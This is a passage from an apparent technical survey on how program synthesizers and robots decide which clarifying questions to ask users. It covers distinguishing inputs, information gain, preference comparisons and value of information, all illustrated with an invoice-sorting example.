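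A pragmatic reading can make a question unnecessary, depending on which cases the person chose. Suppose the user's only demonstration had been Y, the paid invoice for $14,000. That eliminates the rule "unpaid". Starting from the same prior probabilities, a literal learner gives "over $10,000" a probability of 0.86 and "every invoice" 0.14. If it leaves a small invoice in the inbox, the expected loss is 1.4 minutes, so a one-minute question is worth asking. A learner that expects teaching gives the two rules probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, because a teacher of "every invoice" would probably have shown something else. The expected loss from guessing falls to about 0.6 minutes, so the question is no longer worth asking.

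With the two large unpaid invoices, assuming the user chose them to teach makes less difference. The learner can now leave W in the inbox without asking, with an expected loss of 0.14 minutes instead of 1. Guessing would still lose about 3.4 minutes on X and 3.3 on Y, so the learner should ask about both. The pragmatic calculation gives it better probabilities for choosing its questions, but only the user can tell it whether amount or payment status matters.

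The calculation also depends on which examples the user could choose from. If every invoice in the inbox was large and unpaid, the user would have had to pick two of those whichever of the three rules they were teaching, and the probabilities return to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People may also fail to demonstrate something they care about, and its absence from the examples is then misleading.

A wrong assumption about how the examples were chosen can do more harm as examples accumulate. Suppose the next three invoices to arrive are all large and unpaid, and the user moves each in turn. A learner that treats them as random examples of the rule gives "over $10,000" a probability of 0.94 and expects a guess about X or Y to waste 0.6 minutes, so it stops asking. But the order in which invoices arrive is not evidence about the rule, so its guesses still have a 40% chance of being wrong for X and 30% for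 Y.

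## The case for asking until one program remains

The learner would find out more from the user saying where one small unpaid invoice belonged than from any number of large unpaid ones. Some researchers in program synthesis therefore argue that the learner should pick revealing cases itself and ask about them until all the remaining programs behave alike.

Unlike guessing, asking until one program remains is guaranteed to eliminate every program that behaves differently from the right one, provided the right one is among the candidates and the user answers correctly. The user then doesn't have to search the output for errors, which is especially useful for a workflow that will run unattended. The technical problem is to reach one program with as few questions as possible.

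### Distinguishing inputs

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, introduced the basic method. A *distinguishing input* is a new case on which two remaining interpretations give different results. Invoice X (small and unpaid) distinguishes "over $10,000" from "unpaid", while Z (large and unpaid) distinguishes none of the three rules. The synthesizer works in a loop:

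1. Find a program P₁ that fits all the examples so far.
2. Search for another program P₂ that also fits them, together with an input x for which P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x).
3. If the search succeeds, ask for the right output for x, add it to the examples and start again. The answer eliminates P₁, P₂ or both.
4. If no such program and input exist, return P₁, because every program that still fits behaves the same way.

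The method searches with an SMT solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or shows that none exist. Jha and colleagues used the method to write short programs that manipulate bits and to work out what deliberately obscured code does. In the second task, no person has to answer the questions, because running the obscured code gives the output.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe a wider family of synthesizers that repeatedly query an "oracle", or source of answers. Some propose a whole program and need a counterexample if it is wrong. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, note that people find it hard to judge whether a program is correct. It is usually easier to say what should happen to one input.

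The method needs consistent answers. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022), which trained a network to choose the inputs, explicitly assumes that the same input always produces the same output. One wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right program, as the misfiled $900 invoice did with a strict version space.

### Conversational Clarification

Mayer and colleagues adapted distinguishing inputs for people who extract data from documents. Their method, Conversational Clarification, starts with the top-ranked program and creates ten alternatives by replacing parts of it with other highly ranked options. It runs the programs on the user's own document and finds the first place where an alternative's output differs from the top program's.

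In the bibliography example, one program extracts "D. Richards" as an author and another extracts "C. D. Richards". The software asks the user which text to highlight, if either. The text the user picks becomes a positive example, but if the user picks neither, both become negative examples, which the program must not extract. The software then learns again from all the examples and looks for the next disagreement. The user also has to say whether "and" belongs in the list of authors, and after two rounds the program is correct.

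Every answer shrinks the set of programs, so the questions must eventually end. In theory there could be exponentially many rounds, but in the user study and most of the benchmarks, no field needed more than five. Participants in the study also made fewer errors with this feature. Sometimes none of the options is right, and the user has to supply an example by hand.

Jha and colleagues' solver can generate new inputs to ask about, whereas Conversational Clarification takes its questions from the user's document. Its users see only real cases, but their answers don't guarantee that the chosen program will work on the next document.

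### Which question to ask first

The first disagreement a synthesizer finds isn't always the most useful one to ask about. Ji and colleagues give an example with nine programs that take two numbers, x and y. Three return 0, x and y respectively. The other six use a comparison to choose between x and y, such as "x if x ≤ y, otherwise y", which returns the smaller number. If that is the right program, asking about the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) identifies it. But a synthesizer that always set x to 0 and never made y negative could go on asking forever, because the right answer would be 0 each time, which also fits the program that returns 0.

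A complete plan for asking is a decision tree, in which each node is a question and each branch is an answer. The best tree minimizes the expected number of questions,

Σ p(h) × (number of questions the tree asks if h is right),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs h. For the invoices, the best tree starts with X. The answer "no" leaves only "over $10,000", which has a probability of 0.6. The answer "yes" leaves "unpaid" and "every invoice", and a question about Y (large and paid) separates those. The expected number of questions is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

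With three rules it is easy to compare every tree by hand. Ji and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They use an approximation called *minimax branch*, which looks only one question ahead. It chooses the question q that minimizes

max over answers a of Σ p(h), summed over the programs with h(q) = a.

Minimax branch picks the question whose least helpful answer leaves programs with the smallest total probability. If the nine programs are equally likely, a good first question is (−1, 1). Four programs return −1, four return 1 and one returns 0, so any answer eliminates at least five. Minimax branch can ask more questions than the best tree, but the ratio of the two numbers of questions grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of programs.

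### Measuring a question in bits

Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, instead choose the question with the largest *information gain*, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the right interpretation. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the uncertainty over the three invoice rules is 1.30 bits. If the user says that X does not belong in Review, no uncertainty about the rule remains. If the user says that it does, "unpaid" has a probability of 0.75 and "every invoice" 0.25, which leaves 0.81 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 bits, so asking the question removes 0.97 bits on average.

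There is a quicker way to calculate this. Each rule fully determines its answer, so the information gain equals the entropy of the answer itself:

gain(q) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), summed over the possible answers a.

The best question is therefore the one whose answer the learner is least able to predict.

| Invoice asked about | Probability of "yes" | Information gain (bits) | Probability left after the least helpful answer | Expected questions if asked first |
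|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: small, unpaid | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Y: large, paid | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| W: small, paid | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Z: large, unpaid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 |

X is the best choice by all three measures. For yes-or-no questions, minimax branch and information gain always agree, because both rank highest the question whose chance of a "yes" is closest to one half. They can disagree when a question has more than two possible answers. A question that splits the probability 0.5 and 0.5 gains one bit, while one that splits it 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 gains 1.7 bits. Minimax branch would still choose the even split, because its least helpful answer leaves programs with a total probability of 0.5 rather than 0.55.

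### Choosing among too many programs

These calculations are simple with three rules, but Ji and colleagues' text-editing tasks typically had about 10²⁵ possible programs. Their algorithm SampleSy draws a random sample of the programs that still fit, weighted toward likelier ones, and applies minimax branch to the sample. An SMT solver searches for the best input without trying every one. Sampling continues while the user thinks about an answer, which keeps the wait for the next question to about two seconds. A sample of 20 programs worked almost as well as one of up to 5,000.

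SampleSy stops only when no question can separate the remaining programs. A second algorithm, EpsSy, accepts a small risk of error to stop earlier. It stops if nearly all the sampled programs behave identically. It can also take a likely program from another synthesizer and test it with questions on which at least half of the competing sampled programs produce a different output. A wrong program would have roughly a one-in-two chance of passing each such question, and about a 3% chance of passing the five that EpsSy requires.

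Ji and colleagues compared both algorithms with one that picked distinguishing inputs at random. A simulated user answered every question correctly.

| Average number of questions | Program repair (16 tasks) | Text editing (150 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing inputs | 12.96 | 4.08 |
| SampleSy | 7.38 | 3.46 |
| EpsSy | 6.54 | 2.91 |

EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.60% of runs. Ji and colleagues report that the random strategy needed 38.5% more questions than SampleSy on repair tasks and 13.9% more on text tasks. It needed 54.4% and 35.0% more than EpsSy, respectively. These percentages are smaller than the averages in the table imply, perhaps because a few hard tasks skew the averages. Choosing questions carefully helps with hard repairs, but on ordinary text tasks SampleSy saved less than one question on average.

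When SampleSy's prior treated all programs as equally likely, it needed 9.94 questions per repair task instead of 7.38, but it still continued until no ambiguity remained. EpsSy's error bound, however, assumes that the prior describes how often each program is the right one.

Ji and colleagues followed these algorithms with LearnSy in 2023. Computing exactly how programs behave on every input is slow, so LearnSy treats agreement between two programs as a random event and estimates its probability. It uses these estimates to find an input with high expected information gain. It performed about as well as earlier methods on interactive tasks and was more efficient. On tasks where software supplied the answers, it reduced the running time of existing synthesizers by up to 43%.

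### Language models as the prior

SampleSy relies on a small, specially designed language whose programs it can represent compactly. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) applies information gain to Python, a general-purpose language. A language model writes a sample of programs that might fit the examples, and the algorithm discards any that don't. It weights the rest by the probability the model gave them before any questions, then asks about the input with the largest estimated information gain.

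No algorithm can decide for every pair of Python programs whether they always behave alike. Chan and Cotterell therefore draw N random inputs of the kind the program is meant to handle, and count two programs as equivalent if they agree on all of them. If a program with prior probability p agrees with the right program on the whole sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

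(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

For example, with p = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and N = 256, the error rate is at most 3.9%. A larger sample lowers this bound but also reveals more differences between programs, which may take more questions to resolve.

The algorithm stops as soon as one group of equivalent programs has more than half the probability. Let p now be the prior probability of the right group, and suppose it starts at one half or less. If even the most predictable answer to each question provides at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

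⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1.

If p is one in a thousand and γ is 0.7, the algorithm needs at most 13 questions. But it may stop at a wrong group if that group had a higher prior probability than the right one and fits every answer. In the invoice example, it would ask nothing, because "over $10,000" already has a probability of 0.6, and it would be wrong 40% of the time. The algorithm asks fewer questions partly because it does not guarantee that no ambiguity remains.

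Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, using six small open-weight models. Compared with an agent that chose its own questions, the algorithm improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. Five of the six models benefited, but Ministral-8B became less accurate. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy, at 41.5%. All six models are far weaker than current ones, so the comparison is better evidence about the method than about what language models can now achieve.

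Other ways of choosing questions led to about the same accuracy but took more rounds. Much of the remaining error came from the models' overconfidence, since the most probable group was right far less often than its probability suggested. Better questions could not correct this once the algorithm had stopped asking.

### Asking about behaviour

All these methods ask for the right output on a particular input. Providing that output can be a lot of work if it is a large table or an edited photo of a crowd. Barnaby and colleagues designed Socrates to instead ask multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave in a described situation.

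Their user Alice, who wants to blur every face but her own, might receive this question. Imagine a photo of Alice, who is blonde and smiling, with two friends. One friend is smiling but not blonde and stands on the far left. The other is blonde but not smiling. Which people should stay unblurred? The four programs that fitted her original photo give different results:

| Program | People left unblurred |
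|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice |
| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and the smiling friend |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and the blonde friend |
| Blur everyone who is not leftmost | The smiling friend |

The first three results are answer choices, and "none of the above" covers the fourth, so Alice can identify her program with one answer instead of editing another photo.

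Formally, a question Q consists of a condition φ on the input and several possible behaviours ψ₁, …, ψₖ. Under that condition, every candidate program must show exactly one of the behaviours. If Hᵢ is the set of candidates that show behaviour ψᵢ, the question's *disambiguation power* is

DP(Q) = 1 − max over i of |Hᵢ| / |H|.

This is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate. It resembles minimax branch but gives every program equal weight. Alice's question has a disambiguation power of 3/4 over the four programs shown. Socrates aims to maximize

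DP(Q) − λ × C(Q),

where C(Q) counts the basic statements in the question and its answers, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without the penalty, it might describe a photo of twelve people in order to eliminate a few more programs.

The same approach would work for the invoices. The learner could ask which of X and Y belong in Review. The user could answer "only Y", "only X" or "both", and each answer would identify one rule. This question gains the full 1.30 bits and has a disambiguation power of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for a question about X alone, but it is more complex because it describes two invoices instead of one. If complexity counts only the attributes that describe the invoices, which are two for X and four for X and Y together, the combined question scores higher as long as λ is below 1/6.

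### How Socrates builds a question

Searching for the condition and the answers together would take too long, so Socrates starts with the condition. For each pair of programs, it deduces when their outputs must differ. A solver then combines these findings into one condition that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each added detail. This order makes the search manageable but can miss the best question.

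Next, Socrates groups the programs by what they would do under the condition. If there are too many groups, it merges them into three or four of similar size, so that any answer rules out a reasonable share of the programs. For each group, it looks for the shortest description that fits every program in the group and none outside it.

Barnaby and colleagues illustrate this with three programs that add two columns of a table. One keeps every row, another first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and the third first removes rows with a zero there. The question uses a table with two rows, which have −1 and 0 in that column. Listing every cell would describe each result in full, but "the table has 2 rows" is enough to identify the program that keeps every row. Each of the other two answers consists of the row count, 1, and the first number in the remaining row.

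A language model, GPT-4o, translates the logical question into English. The user's answer removes the programs that don't match it, and the process repeats until all the remaining programs are equivalent. Barnaby and colleagues tested the main steps by replacing them with simpler ones. Accepting any condition that separated two programs roughly doubled the number of rounds, and grouping programs at random increased it by 84%. Without the search for short descriptions, the answers became almost three times as complex.

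### Results on 157 tasks

The test covered 95 tasks on tables and JSON files, which store data in nested fields, and 62 tasks on editing or finding images. Each run started with two examples and a set of programs that fitted them. A simulated user then answered every question correctly. Barnaby and colleagues checked the final programs by hand and counted a task as solved only if its program gave the same output as the correct one on all possible inputs.

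Socrates solved 100% of the tasks. On tables and JSON, SampleSy solved 77.5% and LearnSy 76.2%. The baseline on images was SmartLabel, which extends SampleSy's approach to allow for image recognition errors. It solved 85.5%. The average number of questions was similar except on JSON, where Socrates asked more.

| Average number of questions | Socrates | SampleSy | LearnSy | SmartLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
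| Tables (80 tasks) | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 | – |
| JSON (15 tasks) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |
| Image editing (37 tasks) | 4.1 | – | – | 3.7 |
| Image search (25 tasks) | 4.0 | – | – | 4.5 |

The other systems failed mostly because they compared programs only on a fixed set of inputs, averaging 75 for the table tasks and 375 for JSON. Once the remaining programs agreed on all of these inputs, the systems stopped and returned one program at random, even if the programs would have differed on other data. Socrates analyzes the conditions under which programs differ, so it can find a disagreement that no input in the set reveals. Its check is also limited, because it follows loops only for a fixed number of repetitions.

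How much the difference in accuracy matters depends on what the user needs. Ji and colleagues restricted their text-editing questions to the data supplied with each task, because a person cleaning up one spreadsheet doesn't need a program that works on others. By that standard, some programs that Barnaby and colleagues counted as failures would have been good enough. The stricter standard is better for a saved workflow that will run on new data every week.

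The perfect score also depends on the test's assumptions that the right program was always among the candidates and that the simulated user never made a mistake. Barnaby and colleagues prove that under these conditions their algorithm must find the right program, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works at an acceptable speed despite its shortcuts. It doesn't show how often a synthesizer would include the right program among its candidates. Real users do make mistakes, although participants in a separate study answered Socrates's questions more accurately than requests for an output.

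### Questions about differences that never matter

The main objection to removing all ambiguity is that many of the questions make no difference to the user. On 791 text-transformation tasks, Tiwari and colleagues counted how often their learner asked about an input that its current best program already handled correctly, and how often it stopped with a wrong program.

| Inputs considered for questions | Questions where the program was already right | Stops with a wrong program |
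|---|---|---|
| Nearly all inputs | 5,082 | 3 |
| Samples from groups of similar inputs and outputs | 783 | 139 |
| Samples from groups of similar outputs | 276 | 193 |

The most thorough version asked more than six such questions per task. When the learner could choose only from samples from groups of similar cases, it avoided most of these questions but stopped too early more often. Tiwari and colleagues consider stopping too early generally worse than asking too many questions, because the user has to find the error, but they warn that questions that seem pointless can irritate users and make them distrust the system.

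The count overstates how many questions were wasted, because an answer that confirms the current program may also rule out the others. For invoice X, the learner's best guess is "not Review". If the user agrees, this measure counts the question as unnecessary, even though the answer identified the rule.

Other questions are wasted. Suppose the user says that X belongs in Review, which leaves "unpaid" and "every invoice". These rules differ only on paid invoices. If suppliers send paid invoices to a different inbox, both rules file everything correctly, but a synthesizer that asks until one program remains would still ask. If the user will be available later, the learner can wait to ask until a paid invoice arrives. Information gain does not take this into account, since a question about a paid invoice gains 0.81 bits whether forty arrive each week or none ever do.

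## How robots ask about what their demonstrations neglected

A program synthesizer can stop asking questions once all the remaining programs behave alike. A robot learning how someone wants a cup of coffee carried across a table can't reach that point, because it has to learn how much the person cares about each of several things, such as keeping the cup upright and staying clear of a laptop. The importance of each can take any value, so infinitely many combinations remain however many questions the person answers. Many robotics researchers still favour asking, but they need questions that people can answer reliably and a rule for when to stop.

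### Learning weights from demonstrations

Robotics researchers usually describe what a person wants with a *reward function*, which gives a score to every path the robot could take. Each path, or trajectory τ, has measurable features φ₁(τ), …, φₖ(τ), such as its distance from the laptop or the tilt of the cup. The reward is typically a weighted sum of them:

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ).

The weight θᵢ measures how much feature i matters to the person, and an interpretation is a complete set of weights.

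People guide robot arms imperfectly, so a strict version space would soon be empty. The standard model instead assumes that the person is *noisily rational*, which means that better trajectories are more likely but none is impossible:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(τ)).

If β is 0, the person moves at random, and if it is very high, the person almost always chooses the best trajectory. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior to get a posterior over the weights, a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

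Suppose the arm can take a near route or a far route past the laptop, and the far one scores one unit higher on distance but the two are otherwise equal. With β at 1, someone whose weight for the laptop is 2 takes the far route 88% of the time, while someone with a weight of 0 takes it half the time. Five demonstrations of each route are about 77 times as probable under a weight of 0 as under a weight of 2, so the robot concludes that the laptop hardly matters.

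### Unimportant or merely neglected

That conclusion is wrong if the person cared about the laptop but was concentrating on the cup. Distance to the laptop is then an *underspecified feature*, an aspect of the task that matters to the person but that the demonstrations did not convey. *Robots That Know What to Ask* allows for this by giving each feature its own attention parameter:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

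If the attention parameter for the laptop is 0, the laptop's term disappears whatever its weight. Each route then has a probability of one half whether the weight is 2 or 0, so even a thousand such demonstrations would leave the two weights as probable as before. The formula contains only the product βᵢθᵢ, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and one who isn't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0) behave identically.

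Demonstrations can mislead even about things people pay attention to. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. People may still recognize the behaviour they want even if they can't or wouldn't perform it themselves.

### Asking which of two trajectories is better

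Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot generate two trajectories and ask which one the person preferred. Choosing is easier than steering an arm with many joints or putting a number on how good a movement is. The usual model of the answer, known as Bradley–Terry, is

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

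The person picks the better trajectory 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 2, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when they differ by 0.1.

Sadigh and colleagues chose each pair by *volume removal*, which aims to rule out as much of the space of plausible weights as possible. In a driving simulation, their method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

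Volume removal favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. This is sensible if the person always answers correctly, but causes problems if answers are noisy. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one its owner wants. To divide the range in half, it asks whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. The owner can't tell these apart, so the answer is unpredictable but useless. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score for volume removal. They attribute the method's practical success to its search usually settling on some other question before it finds that one.

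They proposed choosing the pair with the most information gain, also known as mutual information. When answers are noisy, this is

gain(Q) = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ).

The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which indicates how hard the person would find the question. The second term is zero for exact answers.

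Suppose the robot considers its owner equally likely to prefer slow or fast movements. If it asks "4.9 or 5.1?", either kind of owner would choose between the two speeds at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. If it asks "2 or 8?" and the owner picks the speed that matches their taste 95% of the time, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is only 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. Volume removal gives the two questions the same score.

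In user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method per task, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. But the method depends on a good model of which differences people can perceive, and a poor model would make hard questions look easy.

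A comparison can reveal something about a feature only if the two trajectories differ in it. If the laptop is in a far corner, no question about that scene will show how close to it the arm may go. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot change the scene in simulation. It samples several plausible sets of weights, works out the best trajectory for each and looks for the most informative pair. It repeats this while varying the environment, for example by replacing grass with gravel on a delivery robot's route. Its questions produced more accurate rewards than those of earlier methods, and participants reported a lower mental workload.

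### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 paper also proposed a stopping rule. Each question has a cost c(Q), which might reflect the time it takes or how many similar questions the person has already answered. The robot looks for the question with the highest value of

gain(Q) − c(Q)

and stops if even that value is negative. With a cost of 0.2 bits per question, the robot would ask "2 or 8?" at the start and would stop once the best remaining question gained less than 0.2 bits.

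The proof that stopping is optimal relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal, so several questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If no single question provides enough information to be worth asking, a series of questions won't either.

This argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. An early answer can make a later question more informative than any question was at the start, so the rule can stop too soon. A similar difficulty affected another 2019 result, which guaranteed that choosing the best question at each step would be nearly as good as choosing the best sequence. Bıyık and colleagues write in their 2020 article that information gain lacks the property needed for such a guarantee.

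The rule also weighs the person's time against bits of information, so someone has to decide how many bits a minute is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this value in simulations so that the robot stopped asking at about the point where learning levelled off. That avoids redundant questions, but the robot, like a synthesizer, may still ask about differences that never affect what it does.

Choosing questions by information gain can also give people the wrong impression of how well the robot is learning. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that this method favours trajectories that the robot's current estimate rates equally, because the person's choice then breaks a tie. As the estimate approaches the person's real weights, these trajectories have rewards close to zero. The robot is learning, but the person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and may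 conclude that the answers make no difference. Dennler and colleagues instead draw candidates from a region that moves toward the person's favourites, then choose ones that are clearly different. People who tested the method by teaching an arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to gesture preferred it to the alternatives.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Each answer to a two-way comparison provides at most one bit of information, so learning everything from comparisons is slow. Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form the initial posterior and then asks about what remains uncertain. They prove that starting with demonstrations provides at least as much information as starting with questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it.

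In simulations, the robot needed many fewer questions when it started with a single demonstration. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, it had learned as much as it would from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a reaching task.

More demonstrations were not always better. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations were harder to provide, the robot learned more slowly with three than with one. The extra demonstrations made it more confident in the wrong weights, so it needed more answers to correct them.

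Fifteen people also trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They preferred the robot trained with one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one trained with five demonstrations. The robot trained only on demonstrations sometimes didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. But participants did not find the combined method easier, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, so the study is evidence for combining demonstrations with comparisons, not for choosing questions by information gain.

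### Naming the neglected feature

DemPref's posterior treats all features as equally well demonstrated. *Robots That Know What to Ask* introduces a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which tries to work out which features the person neglected and requests new demonstrations of those. It has four steps:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table.
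2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with simulations in which a demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it, and picks the most probable set of neglected features.
3. It names them in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.
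4. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations, but with different attention parameters for the two groups. For distance to the laptop, the parameter is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones. For the features the person handled consistently the first time, it is the other way round.

The comparison in the second step is necessary because features naturally vary by different amounts. A 20-centimetre spread might be normal for distance to a person but large for height above the table. For each possible set S of neglected features, the robot calculates

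P(S | variances) ∝ P(S) × P(variance₁ | neglected or not) × … × P(varianceₖ | neglected or not).

Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, which is one reason for removing irrelevant features first.

Variance alone doesn't show whether a person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, so the language model makes an initial guess about which features matter, and the new demonstrations are supposed to settle the rest. Someone with an unusual preference, such as wanting the cup kept away from the apple, might never be asked about it. The paper suggests that a future version could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters. For the invoices, that question would be "Does it matter whether the invoice is paid?"

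### What the explanation changed

The researchers tested the request on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They told participants in advance that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another it first showed the trajectory it currently rated best, and in the third it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under every condition.

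The reward scale ran from 0 for the worst available trajectory to 1 for the best. The table gives the average change after the new demonstrations.

| What the robot did before asking | How it learned from the demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | Same attention for all | −0.018 |
| Showed its current trajectory | Same attention for all | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | Same attention for all | −0.017 |
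| Named the neglected feature | Attention adjusted by feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only when the robot also changed how it learned. When the researchers applied the adjusted attention to the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanation therefore helped most clearly by justifying the adjustment. A robot that has asked someone to focus on the laptop can reasonably assume that they did, but without guidance they might have focused on anything.

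Most people who received the explanation reported emphasizing the feature the robot had named, while those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the explanation did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it. Another five preferred watching the robot first because they could then correct a specific trajectory.

The explanation in the study always named the right feature, and the original demonstrations were a fixed set instead of the participants' own. The study therefore tested whether people could use a correct diagnosis. Evidence that the robot can make such a diagnosis comes from simulations, where it generally learned faster with ASQ than by asking about randomly chosen features. The simulated demonstrators' attention was either fully on or fully off, unlike real people's. The study also didn't test whether ASQ can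 recognize when a person doesn't care about a feature, since the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered.

The request was ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than they had without guidance. Others kept it as far away as possible, so the demonstrations varied more in the feature the robot was trying to learn about.

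### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

In ASQ, the robot asks people to demonstrate again what they failed to convey the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot generates trajectories itself and asks the person to choose between them. It first edits the posterior it learned from the demonstrations into what the paper calls an informed prior, which treats three groups of features differently.

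| Feature | Starting estimate of its weight | Confidence in that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | None, so all values are equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, but lower if the language model was unsure |

In the first and last groups, the robot already has a fairly firm estimate. Most of its uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain formula picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. It then interprets each answer as if the other features had not affected the choice.

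Merker and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features. With the informed prior, reward averaged 13.0% higher than with standard active preference learning after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, in a task where the robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person. The demonstrations for that task had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

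A version that discounted only the irrelevant features was better than the standard method but worse than the full informed prior. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the neglected features. The standard method has to use its first questions to correct those errors. But if the robot wrongly classifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and starts out worse.

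Twelve people then answered comparison questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. The prior and the explanations improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The robot again had the correct diagnosis from the start, and the demonstrations that neglected a feature came from a simulation.

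Merker and colleagues compared these workload ratings with those of the people who had given new demonstrations in the ASQ study. Physical demand was far lower for people who clicked on a preferred trajectory than for those who moved a robot arm (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with 12 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show that comparing trajectories takes less thought than giving a demonstration.

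Focusing on one feature for too long can also make the robot worse at balancing it against the others. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward later declined. The model limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight for the neglected feature grew, the others shrank. Answers that considered only that feature did not indicate how large its weight should be relative to the others. One participant in the study was similarly not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention to more features as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

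## The case for asking only when the answer is worth its cost

Information gain measures how much an answer would reveal about the rule, but most users just want their invoices in the right place, and a learner can often put them there without knowing the rule. On the decision-theoretic view, a learner should therefore ask only if it expects the answer to improve its action by enough to outweigh the burden of asking, not merely because it is uncertain.

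Suppose the learner's best guess about an invoice is wrong with probability p. A wrong guess costs L minutes, a question c, and leaving the invoice for the user k. Without asking, the learner can guess at an expected cost of pL or hold back at a cost of k, and it should choose the smaller. A reliable answer prevents the error, which leaves only the cost of the question. So the learner should ask when

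c < min(pL, k).

The right-hand side is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from acting after an answer instead of before it. The table gives this value for k = 3, in minutes, for the four invoices.

| Invoice | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Value of an answer if L = 10 | Value of an answer if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: small, unpaid | 0.4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Y: large, paid | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
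| W: small, paid | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
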